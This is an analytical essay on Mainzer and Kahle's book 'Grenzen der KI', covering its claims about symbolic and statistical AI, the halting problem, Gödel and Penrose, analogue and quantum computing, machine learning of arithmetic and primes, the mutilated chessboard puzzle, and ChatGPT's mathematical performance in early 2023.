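# "Grenzen der KI – theoretisch, praktisch, ethisch" by Klaus Mainzer and Reinhard Kahle

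## The book, its authors and its reception

*Grenzen der KI* (2022), by Klaus Mainzer and Reinhard Kahle, is a short German book about what artificial intelligence (AI) cannot do. Its subtitle, *theoretisch, praktisch, ethisch*, refers to three kinds of limits: those that follow from logic and mathematics, those of current techniques, and those that ethics and law should set. The English edition, *Limits of AI* (2024), adds a section on the chatbot ChatGPT.

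Mainzer, a philosopher of science born in 1947, works on complexity, computability and the philosophy of technology. When the English edition appeared, he was an emeritus of the Technical University of Munich, a senior professor in Tübingen and president of the European Academy of Sciences and Arts. The book's account of chaos theory follows his *Information* (2016), as the authors acknowledge in a note, and its last chapter cites *Local Activity Principle* (2013), which he wrote with the circuit theorist Leon Chua.

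Kahle is a logician and holds a chair in the theory and history of science at Tübingen. His main field is proof theory, the branch of logic that studies mathematical proofs themselves, and he also writes on the history of modern logic. In the acknowledgements he thanks, among others, the machine-learning researchers Philipp Hennig and Kristian Kersting for discussing his examples with him. Mainzer thanks the steering group of Germany's roadmap for AI standards, a document the fourth chapter cites.

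The book belongs to *Technik im Fokus* ("technology in focus"), a Springer series of compact introductions for general readers. Other volumes cover glass, 3D printing and hydrogen fuel cells. Mainzer had already written one on AI, *Künstliche Intelligenz – Wann übernehmen die Maschinen?* ("when do the machines take over?"), which is also available in English and Chinese.

### Dreyfus and the warning in the preface

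Mainzer and Kahle begin their preface with *What Computers Can't Do*, a bestseller that the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published in 1972. In their reading, Dreyfus showed only the limits of expert systems, programs that store the specialised knowledge of a doctor or an engineer as rules. They think he was right about those systems. An instructor can teach the first hours of driving from a textbook, but after that the learner has to practise, and nobody perfects a golf drive by following instructions.

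Mainzer and Kahle think Dreyfus made his claim too general. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of rules, overcame many of the limits he had described. (Mainzer and Kahle date the change to the 1970s; most histories put the revival of neural networks in the 1980s.) They add that Dreyfus rather meekly gave a later edition a title about what computers cannot *yet* do. This is the weakest part of their account, because the English title, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, sounds more defiant than meek, and they concede in a footnote that it can be translated that way. The case against Dreyfus's limits has to rest on what neural networks later achieved.

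Mainzer and Kahle conclude that a limit of AI holds for particular domains, systems and bodies of knowledge at a particular stage of development. A limit also does not make a technology obsolete. Rule-based systems still run logistics in the car industry and control systems in medicine, although hardly anyone now thinks of them as AI.

Mathematics might be an exception. A problem that nobody has solved so far sets only a provisional limit, but neither human nor artificial intelligence can solve one that is undecidable in principle. Mainzer and Kahle doubt that AI could ever find solutions the way human mathematicians do, because of the amount of background knowledge involved, though they say that this cannot be excluded in principle. By the preface's own standard, this doubt should be dated to 2022.

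They also defend the subject against the charge that it is purely academic. The security of encryption depends on such abstract mathematical questions, and the prospect of quantum computers makes them more pressing.

### Symbolic, statistical and hybrid AI

The first chapter starts with algorithms in the ancient sense. Geometers broke constructions into elementary steps with compass and ruler, and algebraists broke the solution of equations into steps that a machine could in principle carry out. For Mainzer and Kahle, the question of AI begins with how far a machine can develop such steps by itself as well as execute them. They use the test that Alan Turing, the British logician and computer pioneer, proposed in 1950, which counts a machine as intelligent if nobody can tell its answers from a human's.

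The early programs worked with the rules and formulas of symbolic logic, hence the name *symbolic AI*. Behind them stood a view of the mind on which intelligence is above all the ability to draw logical conclusions. One relic of the period is the programming language Prolog (from the French for "programming in logic"), and the chapter uses it to store a small network of flights. With the names put into English, the program reads:

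```
reachable(X,Y) :- directflight(X,Y).
reachable(X,Y) :- directflight(X,Z), reachable(Z,Y).
directflight(lis,fra).
directflight(fra,muc).
directflight(fra,str).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma between two conditions means "and". So Y is reachable from X if there is a direct flight, or if there is a direct flight from X to some Z from which Y is reachable. The last three lines are facts: Lisbon to Frankfurt, Frankfurt to Munich, Frankfurt to Stuttgart. (The book has the airport codes in capitals. Prolog treats a capitalised name as a variable, so in that form the program would confirm a connection between any two places whatever.)

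Suppose someone enters the query `reachable(lis,str)`. The first rule fails because no fact records a direct flight from Lisbon to Stuttgart. The second rule requires a direct flight from Lisbon to some Z from which Stuttgart is reachable. Frankfurt fits, because Lisbon has a direct flight to Frankfurt, and Stuttgart is reachable from there by the first rule and the last fact. The answer is therefore yes, even though nobody entered this connection, and a user can check every step.

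Mainzer and Kahle give two reasons why this approach ran into trouble as the systems grew, both of which are called complexity. The first is the intricacy of the subject matter. The grammar of a language, for instance, is often too complicated to translate into Prolog rules. The second is computing time. Their example is a query for all theoretically possible flight connections, which they equate with the transitive closure of the network, the set of all pairs of airports connected by some chain of flights.

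However, these are two different problems. With twenty airports and direct flights between every two of them, there are 380 ordered pairs, and a standard algorithm computes the closure in roughly 20³, or 8,000, steps. But there are more than 17 quadrillion routes from one given airport to another that visit no airport twice. Prolog's built-in search follows routes one at a time, so it can end up working through this huge number of routes even when the user only wants to know which airports are connected. If the user adds a return flight from Frankfurt to Lisbon and asks for a city that no flight reaches, the search loops between Lisbon and Frankfurt forever. Newer Prolog systems can avoid this by storing intermediate results. The flight example therefore shows the limits of one way of searching through rules more than the limits of rules themselves.

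Mainzer and Kahle group expert systems, SAT solving and the first neural networks together as "classical or old AI". Expert systems went out of fashion fairly quickly, but SAT solving, which grew out of automated theorem proving, now has wide applications. A SAT solver looks for truth values that make a given logical formula true, and Mainzer and Kahle place the problems it handles at the edge of what is computationally manageable. The first neural networks rarely got beyond toy applications because the computers of the time were too slow and had too little memory.

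The authors describe *statistical AI*, which they also call subsymbolic, as the "new" AI of the twenty-first century. An experienced driver or pilot reacts to a mass of sensory data without reasoning through the situation logically. The authors explain such intuition as recognising patterns and judging probabilities, which improves with experience, and they see nothing mystical in it.

Mainzer (2025) describes the idea mathematically in an essay also called *Grenzen der KI*. A learning algorithm receives finitely many observations (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), for example patients' treatments and how the patients responded. The theory assumes that the pairs are drawn independently from one unknown probability distribution, and the algorithm infers properties of that distribution, such as the probability of a certain output given a certain input. The usual tool is a neural network, which consists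 of layers of simple units joined by connections with adjustable numerical weights. Training compares the network's output with the desired one, traces the error back through the layers and changes the weights until the error is negligible. Unlike symbolic AI, which deduces conclusions from stated premises, statistical AI generalises from cases, and the regularities it finds depend on the distribution of the data.

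*Hybrid AI* has two meanings in the authors' work. In the first chapter, it means combining learning algorithms with logic and stated knowledge. In the last chapter, it covers quantum computers and neuromorphic hardware, whose design imitates the brain. Mainzer's essay contains both meanings. He calls for machines that unite digital, analogue and quantum computing, and recommends joining machine learning to causal learning and to proof assistants, which are programs that check formal proofs step by step. A neural network coupled to a proof assistant on ordinary chips would be hybrid in the first sense only.

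### Theses and chapters

In the abstract to their third chapter, Mainzer and Kahle describe intelligence as degrees of problem-solving ability, which depend on how computable and how complex the problems are, rather than as a single quantity. Symbolic AI fails where nobody can put a skill into rules. For statistical AI, they write in the same abstract that probabilistic learning is unsuitable even for elementary arithmetic. In the abstract to the fourth chapter, they argue that such a system, as long as it remains a black box, is exposed as soon as someone responds to a good answer by asking "Why?". Some problems cannot be solved by any algorithm. In *Limits of AI*, Mainzer and Kahle (2024) therefore call for explainable and reliable AI whose logical and mathematical foundations people can understand and verify.

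| Chapter | First page, German / English | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The concept of AI | 1 / 1 | Algorithms, old and new AI |
| 2. Practical limits | 9 / 9 | Expert systems, causality and statistics, neural networks, quality of data, the frame problem |
| 3. Theoretical limits | 57 / 53 | Learning arithmetic, cryptography, chance, chaos, computability |
| 4. Conceptual limits | 85 / 79 | Reasons, memory, automated programming and proving, background theory, ethics and society |
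| 5. Hybrid AI | 121 / 113 | Neuromorphic and quantum computing, an optimistic and a sceptical outlook |

The second chapter covers the frame problem, an old difficulty in symbolic AI of how a program that reasons about actions can keep track of everything an action leaves unchanged. Although ethics appears in the subtitle, it takes up only one section of about a dozen pages at the end of the fourth chapter.

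The book's theoretical chapter opens with the question of whether a machine can learn to calculate from statistics. It illustrates the value of mathematical knowledge with cryptography, from the widely used RSA method to Shor's algorithm, which would let a quantum computer break it. Two sections then discuss whether a deterministic computer can produce chance and chaos, and roughly the last six pages cover the theory of computability and complexity. The chapter is less about Kurt Gödel, the logician who proved in 1931 that formal systems of arithmetic are incomplete, than the preface's remarks on undecidable problems might suggest. Its bibliography lists many papers on factoring, elliptic curves and interactive proofs but nothing by Gödel; the closest is a paper by the computer scientist Nachum Dershowitz on Roger Penrose's argument against AI. Mainzer's essay introduces Gödel's theorem on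 its second page.

### Editions and reception

The bookseller Schweitzer Online dates the German e-book to June 2022, about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Springer published the English e-book on 31 March 2024 and the paperback a day later. The English edition adds a section of about thirteen pages on what ChatGPT can do, how it works, and what it means for education policy. The first four chapters are eight pages shorter in total, and the whole book has 158 pages, compared with 155 in German. Mainzer and Kahle also added a note to the fourth chapter, granting that a system can "memorize" an argument if its training data already contained an answer to that exact question.

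Although the book is dated 2024, Mainzer and Kahle probably describe ChatGPT as it was in spring 2023. The newest item in the last chapter's bibliography is a newspaper article from 20 March 2023.

Much the same is true of the 2025 essay. The contributions to the volume that contains it come from a conference at the Munich School of Philosophy on 29–31 March 2023, according to the *Vorwort* (foreword) by Rathgeber, Maier and Lesch. Mainzer may have revised his text before publication, but he mentions only ChatGPT's launch and doesn't specify a version. His verdict that ChatGPT cannot do the simplest mathematics may well date from the chatbot's first months.

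No review of either edition has been found. Mainzer cites the book in a later essay to support the statement that ChatGPT guesses and associates. The German edition predates ChatGPT, so the citation can support only the general point that learning from statistics involves no logical or causal reasoning.

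## What Gödel's and Turing's theorems mean for AI

In 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose computer, Turing described what a computer is. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into squares and a head that reads, writes and erases symbols on it, following a finite list of instructions. One such machine can imitate all the others. Most computer scientists accept Church's thesis, named after the logician Alonzo Church, that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because it links an informal idea to a mathematical one, but the rival definitions of an algorithm have all turned out to be equivalent to Turing's. If the thesis is right, no AI program on a digital computer, however fast, can solve a problem that no Turing machine can solve.

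### The halting problem and incompleteness

Some programs finish and others run forever. To solve the halting problem, one would need a single procedure that works out, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. No such procedure exists, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose there is a program H that always finishes and is always right. H(p, x) returns "yes" if program p stops on input x, and "no" if it doesn't.
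2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D computes H(p, p), that is, whether p stops when its input is its own text. If the result is "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If it is "no", D stops.
3. Run D on its own text, d. If D stops on d, then H(d, d) is "yes", so D loops. If D does not stop on d, then H(d, d) is "no", so D stops.
4. Either way there is a contradiction, and it came from assuming H. So H does not exist.

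Mainzer points to a related proof about real numbers. With H, a machine could compute a number that differs from the first computable number in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. This number would be computable but would differ from every computable number, which is a contradiction.

He then derives incompleteness from the halting problem. A formal system has axioms and rules so exact that a machine can check any alleged proof. Suppose such a system can express statements about programs, is complete (it proves or refutes every statement) and is sound (it proves only truths). A machine could then find out whether a program p stops on an input x by going through all strings of symbols, shortest first, and checking whether each one proves "p stops on x" or "p never stops on x". Because the system is complete, the machine would eventually find such a proof, and because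 the system is sound, the proof's conclusion would be true. This would solve the halting problem, which no machine can do, so no sound system of this kind is complete.

Mainzer gives this argument in two sentences and doesn't state the assumption that the system is sound. The argument depends on it, because an inconsistent system proves every statement and is therefore trivially complete. Gödel's 1931 proof used a weaker assumption, and the logician J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency alone is enough.

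Both theorems still allow many individual questions to be settled. If a program does stop, anyone can find out by running it and waiting, and many programs that never stop are easy to recognise. Other undecidable problems also have easy cases. No algorithm can determine for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, yet 2x + 4y = 1 has none, since the left side is always even, and x² − 2y² = 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2. Several AI systems proved long-open conjectures in 2026. Each of these proofs settled a single case, so it is compatible with both theorems.

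The halting theorem doesn't strictly apply to a real computer, because its memory is finite. A machine with one kilobyte of memory and no further input has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. If it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. But that number has 2,467 digits, so the test is unusable. In practice, no automatic method can verify all software, although people can prove particular programs correct. In *Mathematical algorithm design for deep learning under societal and judicial constraints*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2025) draw this conclusion from Turing's theorem and its generalisation by Henry Rice.

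### Intelligence by degrees

Mainzer and Kahle grade intelligence by the computability and complexity of problems, and logicians and computer scientists have worked out both scales.

The scale of computability is defined using *oracle machines*, which Turing introduced in 1939. An oracle machine is an ordinary Turing machine that can also query a black box, which returns the correct answer in a single step. Problem A is no harder than problem B if a machine with an oracle for B can decide A. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem can decide whether any given ordinary program stops. However, the four steps above also apply to machines with this oracle, so the halting problem for those machines is harder still. The same argument applies at every level of the scale, so there is no hardest problem.

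Even when a problem is decidable, its complexity can limit what a machine can do. The class P contains the problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the problems for which a machine can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

Mainzer also uses oracles to illustrate the division of labour among researchers, who rely on results from neighbouring fields that they cannot judge for themselves. He is right that algorithms can represent this extended kind of intelligence, but a colleague or a database isn't an oracle in Turing's sense. A programmer could write any finite set of borrowed facts into the machine, so such facts add nothing to what is computable in principle.

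The two scales are limited as measures of intelligence because they rank infinite families of problems, while most of what we call intelligent behaviour consists of single tasks. Chess on an ordinary board, for example, has finitely many positions, so in theory a giant table of best moves would solve it, which puts it at the same level as noughts and crosses on these scales.

The claim that undecidable problems also limit human intelligence goes beyond the theorems. Turing's proof is about Turing machines, and it applies to people only if the methods of human mathematicians amount to an algorithm. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every machine, or there are mathematical problems of a fairly simple form that no human could ever solve. Mainzer and Kahle's position fits the second alternative.

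### Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued for the first half in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defended it in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Penrose starts his version from the halting problem. Suppose a procedure A contains every method mathematicians can use to show that a computation never stops. A makes no mistakes, and A(p, x) stops only when it has shown that program p never stops on input x.

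We can give A the same text p twice. A(p, p) depends only on p, so it is a program that runs on p. If k is the text of that program, running k on k is the same computation as A(k, k). If A(k, k) stopped, that would mean k never stops on k, which would be false. So A(k, k) never stops. We have just worked this out, but A cannot, so A does not contain all our methods. Since A could be any algorithm, no algorithm contains them all.

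This argument is better than its reputation. It doesn't depend on the machine's speed, its material or how it learned. Adding the missing truth to A doesn't help, because the enlarged procedure misses another truth.

The argument assumes that A makes no mistakes. It shows only that *if* A is sound, A(k, k) never stops, and a machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that A(k, k) never stops, we would have to know that A, which is supposed to be the sum of our own methods, is sound. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and people don't seem to be better able to establish theirs. Gottlob Frege, who founded modern logic, built arithmetic on laws that he took to be purely logical, but Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902. If human reasoning is fallible, a machine that matches it may be fallible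 too, and Turing remarked in 1947 that the theorems do not rule out an intelligent machine of that sort.

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) finds a second argument in Penrose's later book more interesting. Suppose that I am the formal system F. Adding this supposition to F gives a larger system, F′. Since I know that I am sound, I can see that F′ is sound under the supposition, and so I can see the truth of a sentence that F′ cannot prove. But under the supposition, F′ captures everything that I can see. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whatever F is. Chalmers blames the premise that we know we are sound, which leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that we are machines.

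Some critics of Penrose's argument sympathise with its conclusion. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman wrote that he found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen this conviction. *The Four Sons of Penrose* (Dershowitz, 2005), which Mainzer and Kahle cite, classifies the possible replies to Penrose.

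Refuting Lucas and Penrose does not show that minds are machines, so Mainzer and Kahle's claim about human limits remains an assumption. It is a reasonable one, because nobody has shown a general ability to solve the halting problem.

### Could analogue machines pass Turing's limit?

In his essay, Mainzer also takes a third position, which fits poorly with the book's preface. He argues that analogue computation can in theory overcome some limits of digital computability, and that new hardware modelled on the brain makes this technically feasible.

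Mainzer starts from the fact that digital machines handle whole numbers and fractions, while many quantities in nature vary continuously. A real number such as 4.10327… has infinitely many digits. Following Penrose, he points out that it is difficult to find out in finite time whether two such numbers are equal. A machine that compares ever better approximations will eventually detect a difference if there is one, but it may run forever if the numbers are equal. This is the halting problem again. If a number is defined as 2⁻ⁿ when a certain program stops after n steps, and as 0 when it never stops, then anyone who can tell whether the number equals 0 can also tell whether the program stops.

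Mainzer describes a hierarchy of neural networks in which a network's power depends on the kind of numbers used as its weights. A network *recognises* a language if it accepts exactly the strings of symbols in that language.

In the early model cited in the book, the weights are whole numbers and every neuron is either on or off. A network of n neurons therefore has at most 2ⁿ states. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1956 that such networks can do exactly what finite automata can, which are machines without a tape. They can check whether a string contains an even number of ones, but not whether it has as many ones as zeros, because that would require counting without limit. A network with fractions as weights and feedback between its neurons is as powerful as a Turing machine, because the digits of a single neuron's activity can store a whole tape.

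Siegelmann and Sontag proved in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994) that neural networks with real-valued weights have unbounded computational power if they are given exponential time. In polynomial time their power is limited, but still greater than a Turing machine's. They can then solve exactly the problems in the class P/poly, which are those a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time if it also receives a hint of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input.

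The extra power comes from information stored in the weights. If the nth binary digit of a weight is 1 when the nth program stops and 0 when it doesn't, a network can "solve" the halting problem by reading off the digits, but only because somebody has put the solution into the weight. The logician Martin Davis (2002) made this objection on a mailing list, in *Precision and Turing-computability*, arguing that a real number can encode any set of whole numbers, so it is hardly surprising that arbitrary real weights yield all languages. José Félix Costa (2002) replied in the same thread that the inputs are finite and ordinary, and that the interesting result is the exact match with P/poly. He added that he was not claiming anyone could build such a computer. Given Davis's objection, the theorem still holds but can't be used as an argument for better hardware.

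Such a machine would need infinite precision. If a voltage between 0 and 1 volt stored the weight, the sixtieth binary digit would correspond to less than a billionth of a billionth of a volt, far below the noise in any circuit. Maass and Sontag, in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions*, proved that networks with feedback and this kind of noise cannot recognise many regular languages, the class that finite automata recognise. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) state in their survey, *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, that machines that only have to withstand arbitrarily small disturbances have exactly the power of a Turing machine. The two results are consistent because Gaussian noise is occasionally large. The survey also covers the standard model of analogue computers, machines that solve systems of polynomial differential equations. On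 a bounded range, they compute exactly the real functions that Turing machines compute.

Mainzer also relies on a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1951. Gödel had shown that some sets definable over the whole numbers are undecidable. Mainzer writes that, by Tarski's theorem, every set definable over the real numbers is decidable, but this is true only for definitions built from addition, multiplication, comparison, and the logical words, including "for all real numbers" and "there is a real number". Tarski's method removes these two phrases step by step. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0. *Why ReLU?* (2026) notes that even the narrower question of whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution covers many problems of geometry.

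But no formula in this language defines the set of whole numbers. If we add the sine function, which physics can hardly do without, we can define them as the solutions of sin(πx) = 0, and the theory becomes undecidable. More importantly for Mainzer's purpose, Tarski's method is an ordinary algorithm that runs on a digital computer, so it offers no evidence that analogue machines can do more.

### Medical images on digital hardware

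Mainzer's best example comes from medical imaging. A scanner records measurements y = Ax + e, where x is the image, the matrix A describes the scanner and e is measurement error. Reconstructing x from y is an *inverse problem*, and often there are fewer measurements than pixels. A standard method chooses, among all images that fit the measurements, the one with the smallest sum of absolute pixel values.

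Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022), in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*, proved that no Turing machine can compute such solutions to any desired accuracy for all inputs of a given size. A toy case with two pixels and one exact measurement, a·x₁ + x₂ = 1, shows the difficulty. The best image is nearly (1, 0) if a is slightly greater than 1, but (0, 1) if a is slightly less. A machine that reads a as 1.000… must give an answer after finitely many digits, and the next digit may show that it chose the wrong side. In the worst case, its answer will be off by at least about 0.7, even with more computing power or a better-trained network.

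The result is narrower in practice than the title suggests. In the toy case, both images fit the measurement about equally well, so the machine fails where the data hardly favour either image. The theorem rules out a single solver that works for every possible A, but Boche and colleagues grant that a solver for one fixed problem may still exist, and a given scanner has a roughly fixed A. They restrict their claim to two standard methods of reconstruction and say the barrier may be unrelated to the instabilities of today's networks.

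Mainzer relies on a contrast with analogue machines that comes from a companion paper, *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022). It showed that the barrier disappears on a Blum–Shub–Smale (BSS) machine, at least for real-valued problems; complex-valued ones need a modified formulation. A BSS machine is an idealised computer that stores real numbers exactly and compares them in one step, so in the toy case it checks whether a is greater than 1. No such device exists, and the barrier returns when the inputs are only approximate. *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions* (2026) rejects the BSS machine as a model of neural networks because its exact comparison jumps from 0 to 1, while common networks compute continuous functions. By 2025, Boche and colleagues had acknowledged that analogue computation has no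 generally accepted mathematical model and that conclusions from inverse problems may not transfer to other tasks.

In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) later found similar barriers to classifying real-valued data and training networks. No learning algorithm can recover every real-valued network exactly from data. These barriers disappear when the problem is defined using numbers of limited precision, as digital networks do. But no algorithm can determine in general which rounded values faithfully represent the original continuous problem.

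The newest result, in *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations* (Fono, Wedlich and colleagues, 2026), is about how fast a digital computer can solve linear differential equations, which describe simple electrical circuits. The solutions are computable, but every nontrivial equation has a smooth input signal that a digital computer can generate in polynomial time and whose output is as hard to compute as counting all the solutions of an NP problem. Unless P equals NP, the time needed to compute n correct digits of that output grows faster than any power of n. The theorem also covers a simple standard model of a nerve cell. It describes the worst case, and it doesn't imply that an analogue circuit would do better, since someone would have to read the circuit's output to n digits too.

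Even so, in *Das menschliche Gehirn als Vorbild für künftige Computing-Generationen* ("The human brain as a model for future generations of computing"), Holger Boche, Pit Hofmann and Gitta Kutyniok present neuromorphic hardware as a way to close the gaps in digital computability. They describe chips with *memristors*, components whose electrical resistance changes with the applied voltage, much as the strength of a synapse changes with use. They list stability, temperature drift and long-term reliability among the unsolved problems. These problems limit the precision of the hardware, whereas the BSS machine assumes perfect precision. Their argument that such hardware would save energy is much stronger. The supercomputer El Capitan draws about 29.6 megawatts, while the brain, with an estimated computing power of the same order, draws about 20 watts.

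### Quantum computers

In the abstract of his essay, Mainzer also claims that one can prove in theory that quantum mechanics makes some problems solvable in polynomial time that classical Turing machines cannot solve in polynomial time. This claim is rightly about speed, since a quantum computer computes no function that a Turing machine cannot. The state of n quantum bits corresponds to 2ⁿ numbers, and a classical machine can calculate step by step how they change, to any accuracy required. For 50 quantum bits there are about a quadrillion numbers, so the simulation is extremely slow, but it gives the same results. The halting problem therefore remains undecidable for quantum computers.

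Mainzer and Kahle's main example of the speed-up is Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm for factoring whole numbers. To factor 15, one chooses a number with no factor in common with it, say 7, and divides the powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating with period 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49, whose neighbours, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 respectively with 15. This step fails for some choices, and one then tries another number. For large numbers, finding the period is the hard part, and a quantum computer can do it in polynomial time.

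Shor proved that a quantum computer can factor numbers in polynomial time, but nobody has proved that a classical computer can't. The best known classical methods take longer, but a better one may exist, which is why Ulmann and colleagues write only that quantum algorithms "appear" to offer such a speed-up. Quantum computers do have proven advantages in a restricted setting that counts only an algorithm's queries to a black box. A proof of the kind Mainzer claims, for ordinary yes-or-no problems, would also show that some problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory cannot be solved in polynomial time, which complexity theorists have been trying to prove since the 1970s. The security of RSA against classical computers therefore also rests on an unproved assumption.

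## Whether machines that learn from data can calculate, prove and program

The theorems of Gödel and Turing apply to every computer program. Mainzer and Kahle make a narrower claim about programs that learn from examples. They say that statistical learning is unsuited even to elementary arithmetic, and that statistical regularities do not help with harder questions about numbers either.

### Sums, primes and the digits of π

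Addition might be a problem because of carrying. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, a carry starts in the last column and travels through the other nine. A carry travels on through a column only if the two digits there add up to nine, which happens in about one random column out of ten, so fewer than one in a billion random sums of ten-digit numbers contain a carry that travels this far. The rule for carrying covers such a case without any example, but a network that trains on random sums will hardly ever meet one, so it may get it wrong and still score almost perfectly in a test on other random sums.

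Prime numbers are harder to learn. The chapter cites Kahle's *Primzahlen als Herausforderung* ("Prime numbers as a challenge", 2021). Near one trillion, about one number in 28 is prime, so a program that always answers "not prime" is right 96 per cent of the time without identifying any primes. In *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution*, Kolpakov and Rocke (2024) offer a theoretical explanation for the mathematician Yang-Hui He's experimental findings on how well machines learn primes. They also think it very unlikely that current machine learning would discover the Erdős–Kac law, which states that the number of different prime factors of large numbers follows a bell curve.

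A pattern in the primes can hold for many cases and then fail. The chapter cites a letter in which Leonhard Euler pointed out that x² − x + 41 is prime for every whole number x from 1 to 40. For x = 41, the formula gives 41², which is not prime. Anyone who looks at the formula can predict this, since 41 then divides every term, but someone who sees only the first forty results can't.

The digits of π pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, so a purely statistical predictor can do no better than guess. Yet a short program prints as many of them as anyone likes. There is even a formula that gives a digit in base 16 without calculating the earlier ones:

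π = Σ 16⁻ᵏ · (4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Mainzer and Kahle mention such methods in a note and rightly add that these methods do not establish a regularity in the usual sense. But a program that has the formula doesn't need such a regularity.

All these examples count against learning only from a list of questions and answers. They count less against a system that also learns from textbooks, where the rules are written down, or one that can write and run a program. They also don't count against the use of chance as such. Michael Rabin's primality test, also in the chapter's bibliography, learns nothing from data. It picks numbers at random and uses each of them to look for evidence that a given number is not prime. The test is reliable because a theorem guarantees that a number that isn't prime passes one round with a probability of at most 1/4,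 and forty rounds with a probability below one in a trillion trillion.

### The mutilated chessboard

In the fourth chapter, Mainzer and Kahle move from calculating to proving. One of their examples is an old puzzle, which Kahle works out in *Structure and Structures*. Cutting two opposite corner squares off a plain 8 × 8 board leaves 62 squares, and the puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover them all.

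They cannot, and the proof takes three steps:

1. Colour the squares alternately black and white, as on a chessboard. Opposite corners have the same colour, say white, so the cut board has 32 black squares and 30 white ones.
2. Wherever a domino lies, it covers one black square and one white one.
3. So 31 dominoes would cover 31 squares of each colour, and the board doesn't have them.

The domino puzzle does not mention colours. Kahle describes the colouring as structure that we impose on the board, and he and Mainzer regard this as the creative step. Once the board is coloured, only counting remains. A program that searches only among statements about squares and dominoes will not find the colouring. Kahle and Mainzer trace the puzzle to the philosopher Max Black, who published it in 1946, and remark that he left out the creative part because he started with a chessboard, which is already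 coloured.

The computer scientist John McCarthy had made the puzzle a test for machines long before. In *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*, McCarthy (1964) conjectured that it would be very difficult for programs, because the usual argument does not translate easily into the logic they used. In *Creative Solutions to Problems*, McCarthy (1999) proposed a definition that fits the book's view: a solution is creative if it involves concepts absent from the problem and from the general knowledge surrounding it.

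McCarthy's lectures led to an informal competition for the least creative proof. Shmuel Winograd of IBM found one without colours. The top row has seven squares, and the horizontal dominoes in it cover an even number of them, so an odd number of dominoes must stick out into the second row. They leave an odd number of squares free there, so an odd number stick out into the third row, and so on. The number of vertical dominoes is a sum of seven odd numbers, so it is odd. By the same argument, the number of horizontal dominoes is odd too, so the total would be even, but it has to be 31.

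McCarthy thought this proof was creative as well, and considered computer proofs the truly uncreative ones. One program received 256 true-or-false variables, one for each combination of a square and a direction in which a domino might point from it, and showed in 5.3 seconds on a Pentium that no assignment works. The method doesn't extend to large boards. According to *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (2019), the running time of the SAT solvers of the day grew exponentially with the size of the board. The paper presents a different short argument, which a machine can find much more easily than the colouring argument. The researchers discovered it while analysing proofs that one of their own programs had produced. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) gives compact proofs for larger boards, using a strategy, supplied by people, of scanning the board column by column and calculating with remainders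 modulo 3.

The puzzle is a weaker example than it looks. It shows that one human idea is hard for machines to find, but the 2019 proofs contained a usable idea that their makers had not had. Today the puzzle can't test creativity, because its solution is in many of the texts that language models learn from. Mainzer and Kahle's own note about memorised arguments applies here, and a fair test needs a problem that nobody has solved.

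### ChatGPT in early 2023

Mainzer and Kahle are firmer about this limit in some places than in others. In the 2022 preface, they doubt that AI could ever find solutions as mathematicians do, but they decline to rule it out in principle. Mainzer drops this caution in his 2025 essay, which may go back to a talk in March 2023. He writes that ChatGPT cannot do the simplest mathematics. It might reproduce the definition of a prime number from its training texts, but it cannot work out whether a given number is prime. He also denies that it can write computer programs. In his view, it imitates and recombines stored fragments by guessing, though at an astonishingly high level.

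The English edition of the book cites an early version of *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (2023), the most detailed test from that period. Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues collected 709 tasks, from school algebra to graduate exercises and olympiad problems, and graded the answers by hand from 1 to 5, with 3.5 as the pass mark. The ChatGPT version of 9 January 2023 averaged 3.20. ChatGPT was good at stating definitions and bad at proofs, and it almost never expressed doubt. In one exercise, the version of 30 January had to prove that the sum of two compact sets is compact. (In the plane, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges.) It replied that this was false and gave a filled square, which is compact, as a counterexample.

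This performance is poor, but it isn't an inability to do the simplest mathematics. The January version gave perfect answers to a quarter of all the tasks. GPT-4, released in March 2023, averaged 4.15 on a sample of 170 tasks and failed only the olympiad problems and one graduate chapter, although it still made mistakes in seemingly simple calculations. So Mainzer's verdict was too strong even at the time he may first have given it.

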